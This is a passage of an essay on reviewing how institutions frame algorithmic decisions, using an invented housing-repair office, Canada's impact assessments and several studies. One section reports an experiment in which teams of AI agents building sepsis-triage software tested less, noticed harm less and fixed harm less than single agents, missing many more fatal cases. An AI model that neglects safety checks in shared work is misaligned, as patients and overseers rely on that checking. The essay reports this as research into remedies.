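where n is the number of people, h₀ is the model in use, h ranges over the alternatives, and Topᵢ equals 1 if person i gets a place and 0 otherwise. The bracket counts 1 when the two models disagree about that person. Watson-Daniels and colleagues define this measure for models that predict a single target almost equally well, and extend the approach to different targets and mixtures of them.

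In an invented week, six flats report damp and the surveyor can visit two. The table shows how three models would rank them.

| Flat | Chance of another report | Damp in three months | Risk to the tenant's health |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| F | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the office predicts repeat reports, the surveyor visits flats A and B. If it predicts damp, the surveyor visits A and C, and if it predicts harm to health, C and D. Four of the six flats (67 percent) are therefore flippable, meaning that whether they get a visit depends on which target the office chooses. Flat B gets a visit only if the office predicts repeat reports, and its tenant may simply complain more readily than the others. Flats E and F get no visit under any of the three targets, so their tenants have no stake in the choice among them.

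Watson-Daniels and colleagues applied their method to the health data that Obermeyer's team released. They found that the choice of target could affect who got a place considerably more than the choice among models that predict the same target about equally well. A team that spends months refining a model that predicts spending may therefore be working on the less important decision. The method can also find the smallest and largest share of places that a particular group could receive.

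It can't establish which target is right, but it identifies the people to whom the institution owes a reason. It also needs data on each target, and the housing office has no damp readings until it takes some. Nor does it change the options, since every model in the example rations the same two visits.

### Questions before a project starts

Reviewers have more freedom before an institution has paid for a system. *The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) gives agency staff 132 questions to discuss before they decide whether to build or deploy an AI tool. The team developed the questions over eight months with 32 people from four American public agencies and three community groups. Fifty-two of the questions concern the tool's goal and intended use, and the rest concern social and legal issues, data, and how the agency would run the tool.

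For one question, staff suppose that the tool meets its target completely, then look for new problems this could cause elsewhere. That question might have been enough for the housing office, because a system that closed every request as fast as possible would never send a surveyor. For other questions, staff give evidence that the problem exists and consider whether residents' goals differ from the agency's. San Francisco's *SF AI Playbook* similarly tells staff to define the problem first and then confirm that it needs AI.

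Kawakami and colleagues avoided yes-or-no questions so that staff couldn't treat the guidebook as a form. When the paper appeared, the agencies had planned to try the guidebook but had not yet done so. It is therefore better evidence of what staff think their agencies fail to discuss than of whether discussion helps.

People can also answer good questions poorly. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) describes a class of 37 graduate students who had all studied machine learning. After a 45-minute lecture on how design choices cause harm, the students had half an hour to analyse a system of their choice. Some who chose organ transplants described the task as deciding who *should* get an organ, while others in the same team described it as predicting who *would* get one. Half an hour isn't long, but an agency committee may not spend much longer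 on defining the task.

### The case for not building the predictor

Wang and colleagues think that for many systems the answer should be no unless somebody shows otherwise. They use "predictive optimization" for machine learning that predicts a person's future and helps decide what happens to them. They argue that seven flaws recur in such systems:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
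- The target differs from what matters.
- The training data differ from the place where the system runs.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict.
- Errors fall unequally on different groups.
- A fair appeals process uses up the promised savings.
- People change their behaviour to suit the measure.

After reviewing 387 articles, reports and web pages, they studied eight important systems closely, including the Allegheny tool and the American health algorithm. They found at least partial evidence of every flaw in every system. They conclude that developers and the institutions using these systems should have to justify them, rather than critics having to prove harm one system at a time. Their website offers 27 questions for this purpose, and they think a developer who can't answer them satisfactorily should not go ahead.

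Some of that evidence is only partial, drawn from similar systems or the researchers' own reasoning. Predictions can also do good. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which data-driven advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points, whereas a study of Wisconsin's dropout warnings found weak effects or none. A strict burden of proof might have delayed both programmes. Wang and colleagues partly allow for this, accepting that low stakes weaken the demand for justification and that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. Their alternatives include simple written rules, lotteries among people who qualify, and reforms that make the resource less scarce.

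Simple rules have frames too, but the definition excludes Robodebt, which made no predictions, and a repair system that just books the fastest job. It seems better to apply the burden of proof to any high-stakes frame, whether or not it involves machine learning. To meet that burden, *What is Legitimate Decision Support?* (2022) proposes that a justification should convince the people it is addressed to, and that those offering it should actively seek as many and as varied counterarguments as possible. For the housing office, that would mean asking tenants with recurring damp what is wrong with the target, as well as asking managers to defend it.

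### Whether reviews have changed decisions

The evidence that reviews change frames is thin, but some cases exist. Wang and colleagues describe a proposal to allocate donated kidneys by how long each patient would probably live after a transplant. Critics saw that patients whose kidneys failed young would have a better chance of a transplant, so the score would discourage people from looking after their kidneys. This was one reason the proposal failed. Oregon also dropped a child welfare tool after critics published findings about a similar tool in Allegheny.

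Most known decisions to abandon an AI system come after it has already affected people. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) examined 91 abandoned AI systems from a public incident database. Organisations had dropped 77 of them after deployment, and ethical concerns played a part in 81. They also surveyed practitioners, who described 12 projects that their organisations had abandoned and five that had continued although the respondents thought they should have stopped. Ethical concerns came up in only three of these 17 cases, and development problems in 14.

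A database of public controversies naturally contains deployed systems, and 17 cases are very few. But the contrast suggests that before launch, projects stop mainly because they don't work, cost too much or lose support. Still, a reviewer can sometimes raise a flaw in the frame as a practical problem, because the researchers' list of development problems includes a target that nobody can measure and unsuitable criteria for success.

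Canada has tried to make review routine. A 2019 directive requires federal agencies to complete an algorithmic impact assessment of their automated decision systems, as *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) explains. The answers produce a score and one of four impact levels, which determine the safeguards an agency must adopt. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. Since 2023, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), agencies have had to publish the assessment and the findings of a peer review before launch. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page adds that agencies must update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

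Compliance began slowly. An early Research Money article, *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, cited a newspaper report that agencies had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board, the body behind the directive. In the World Privacy Forum's later *AI Governance on the Ground*, an official who works on the process thought the assessments had improved over five years but were still uneven. Agencies don't have to work with the official's team, though he said the results are better when they do.

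Publishing the assessments has helped some of the people affected. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that an immigration lawyer uses them to understand how software influences decisions about clients, such as whether they may work. This helps because a lawyer can't challenge a frame nobody has described. Evidence that an assessment made a Canadian agency change its target or drop a project is much harder to find. The assessment's design may be part of the reason, since a high score mainly adds safeguards around the system. *Bureaucratic Silences* notes that the effect of impact assessments depends on an institution's incentives and on how it conducts the assessments.

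### Four rules for dividing the work

Each review task could go to whoever has the relevant information, whoever has the power to change the frame, or whoever can prevent the harm with the least expense and effort. It could also go to whoever gains from the system. The table shows which party each rule selects in the case of the housing office.

| Review task | Builder | Deployer | User | Outside body | Suggested owner |
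|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the purpose | | Knowledge, power, cost | | | Deployer |
| Test whether repaints last | Knowledge, cost | Power | | | Builder |
| Find missing repair options | | Power | Knowledge, cost | | Deployer, after asking users |
| Set the threshold for a survey | Cost | Knowledge, power | | | Deployer |
| Hear challenges to the target | | Power, cost | | Knowledge | Outside body |
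| Decide when to stop | Knowledge | Power, cost | | | Deployer |
| Pay for the work | Benefit | Benefit | | | Both |

If power were the only rule for assigning review tasks, the deployer would do all of them, including those it does badly. The sharpest disagreement is over who should check whether repaints last. The builder can compare records from 50 clients. One good study by the builder would cost €20,000, or €400 a client, whereas 50 separate studies at €5,000 each would cost €250,000. But the builder can't change the office's target. The builder should therefore test and report, and the head of housing should decide what to do and be required to answer the report in writing.

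A rule based on what people already know rewards them for not finding out. A builder that never looks at repair records would escape the duty. The rule should therefore cover what a party could learn with reasonable effort. Sometimes the party with the information refuses to share it. The National Academies' *Improving How State and Local Governments Use AI* (2025) recounts how San José struggled to learn from some vendors what data had trained their systems and how accurate the systems were. In November 2023 the city founded the GovAI Coalition, through which public agencies support one another. A group of councils could probably demand a damp study that no council could demand alone.

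The office saves on surveys and the builder earns fees, so benefit is a good guide to who should pay for the review. But both gain if the review finds nothing wrong, which makes benefit a poor basis for choosing who judges the results. None of the four rules directly accounts for independence, the main reason to involve an outside body. In the example, that body could be the Housing Ombudsman, which also sees complaints about many landlords.

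The officers know which jobs don't fit the list, so asking them takes little effort. But because human oversight has limits, their duty should be limited to reporting what they see, and the office must give them somewhere to report it.

### What teams of AI agents suggest about shared duties

Even a careful division of tasks can fail if each party assumes that another is overseeing the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to work by Shen and colleagues, studied this problem in teams of AI agents. The researchers asked either a single agent or a team of one manager and eight programmers to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

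The agents had instructions to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95 percent meant treating at least 27 people, which brings the average cost to $1,445 even with no false alarms.

The teams' software missed more sepsis cases than the single agent's. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but only 1 to 5 points for the other two models. On a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so a model's result on one task does little to predict its result on another. The researchers then tried different ways of organising the sepsis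 teams.

| Change to the team | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| Agents review one another's work, with or without a focus on safety | Did not reliably close it |
| Every programmer is told they are responsible for the safety of the whole | Did not reliably close it |
| Programmers must pass safety concerns to the manager | Did not reliably close it |
| All agents share a group chat | Narrowed it for two models |
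| The manager publishes a safety specification | Helped modestly and unevenly |
| One programmer is named safety lead and may change any file | Worked well for three of the five models |
| Safety lead and specification together | Closed it reliably |

The researchers used a language model to read the transcripts and found that teams tested the finished software less often, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix the harm they noticed. Once they accounted for these three behaviours, the single agent's average advantage fell from 24 points to 4. The specification seemed to work differently, by making the agents more cautious in their own parts of the job. On the news recommender, the combined approach was again the most reliable, but diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap.

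These agents have no careers, pay or fear of a manager, the usual explanations for why office workers stay silent. Responsibility diffused anyway, so dividing up the work may be enough to cause it. Human institutions should therefore take the result seriously, but we can't assume the same numbers would hold for them, because people talk outside their assigned tasks, remember old cases and sometimes feel loyal to a tenant. The experiment also tested only Claude models. The findings apply more directly to an office that runs its repairs with a team of such agents.

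A more basic difference is that the agents' instructions stated the safety goal. In a frame error, the problem is often that the goal is missing. The experiment supports giving one person responsibility for the outcome and the authority to act, but it doesn't show that this person would notice a wrong target. The housing office would need both parts of the arrangement that worked: a named manager who can change the job list and hold back closures, and a published standard such as "a repaired wall must be dry three months later".

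### Review as paperwork, and institutions that review themselves

Pandey and Saxena argue that more procedure can make matters worse. Agencies record what fits their forms, such as the number of meetings and the themes of comments, and lose what doesn't, especially the demand that a system not exist. They can then truthfully report that they consulted the public. If Pandey and Saxena are right, a frame review could easily become another formality.

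Their own comparison suggests a partial remedy. In Oakland, the city council may approve surveillance technology only after considering the recommendation of a Privacy Advisory Commission and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. Oakland thus makes review a condition of the decision, whereas Allegheny County presented its consultation as an achievement. *The urban right to AI* (2026) would similarly require each city project to pass checks before it proceeds. A project could fail if, for example, nobody can independently audit the system. A panel could later recommend suspending, narrowing or undoing the project.

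A legal power is of little use without staff. Oakland's commission has nine volunteer members and no full-time employees, and a lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney's office had not supplied documents the commission had requested. Exceptions can also weaken the power. Detroit passed a similar law in 2021 but let the police department define the emergencies in which it could act without the council's approval.

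An institution could test whether its reviewers catch flaws by submitting a proposal with a known one, such as a repair system that minimises the time taken to close requests. If the reviewers approve it, their earlier approvals are little evidence that those proposals were sound.

Outside reviewers reduce the problem of institutions judging their own work, but they need the right material and enough time. Under Canada's directive, experts examine an agency's assessment and its supporting documents for content, technical soundness and ethics, according to guidance from the Government of Canada (2025). Reviewers who start from those documents may never learn about an option the agency left out.

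Black and colleagues describe an outside review of the American lender Upstart, which agreed in 2020 with the civil rights organisation NAACP and the law firm Relman Colfax to an investigation of its lending model. The investigators found a legally relevant gap between Black and white applicants, then searched for a fairer model by trying different combinations of inputs. They found a candidate, but the search took so long that Upstart had already updated its model. They had also varied only the inputs, although changing the prediction target might have improved fairness more. Such agreements should let reviewers question the target and should require the company to tell them before it changes the model.

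### When to reopen a frame

A frame that was reasonable when chosen can become harmful later, so a single review isn't enough. Fixed triggers for review help because the decision to look for a mistake is no longer left to the official who would have to admit it. In the Robodebt case, tribunal members repeatedly rejected income averaging, but the department corrected those cases one at a time and kept using the method.

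Suppose the housing office normally receives 40 appeals a year and eight succeed. It could commit in advance to a review if 15 or more succeed in any year. Successful appeals are a useful signal because someone has looked at the case again, but they depend on tenants having the time and confidence to appeal. If the office made its appeals form longer, fewer appeals might succeed even as the walls got worse.

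Random checks don't have this weakness. Each quarter, the office could revisit 60 walls that it repainted a year earlier and reopen the frame if 15 or more were damp again. If repaints fail at the usual 15 percent, a check would reach 15 damp walls by chance about 3 percent of the time, or roughly once in ten years. If the failure rate had doubled to 30 percent, each check would have an 84 percent chance of catching it.

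Some triggers for review should depend on events instead of results, as Canada's rule about changes in function or scope does. For the housing office, the most important such event would have been buying an AI system to meet a fifteen-year-old target.

A trigger also needs a consequence, or the office may notice it and do nothing. When a trigger goes off, the named manager could stop the system from automatically closing damp requests until the head of housing either changes the target or publishes reasons for keeping it. This puts the burden of proof on the office when it has the most reason to doubt its frame. The pause will sometimes delay good repairs needlessly, so it should cover only damp requests, not those for locks or boilers.
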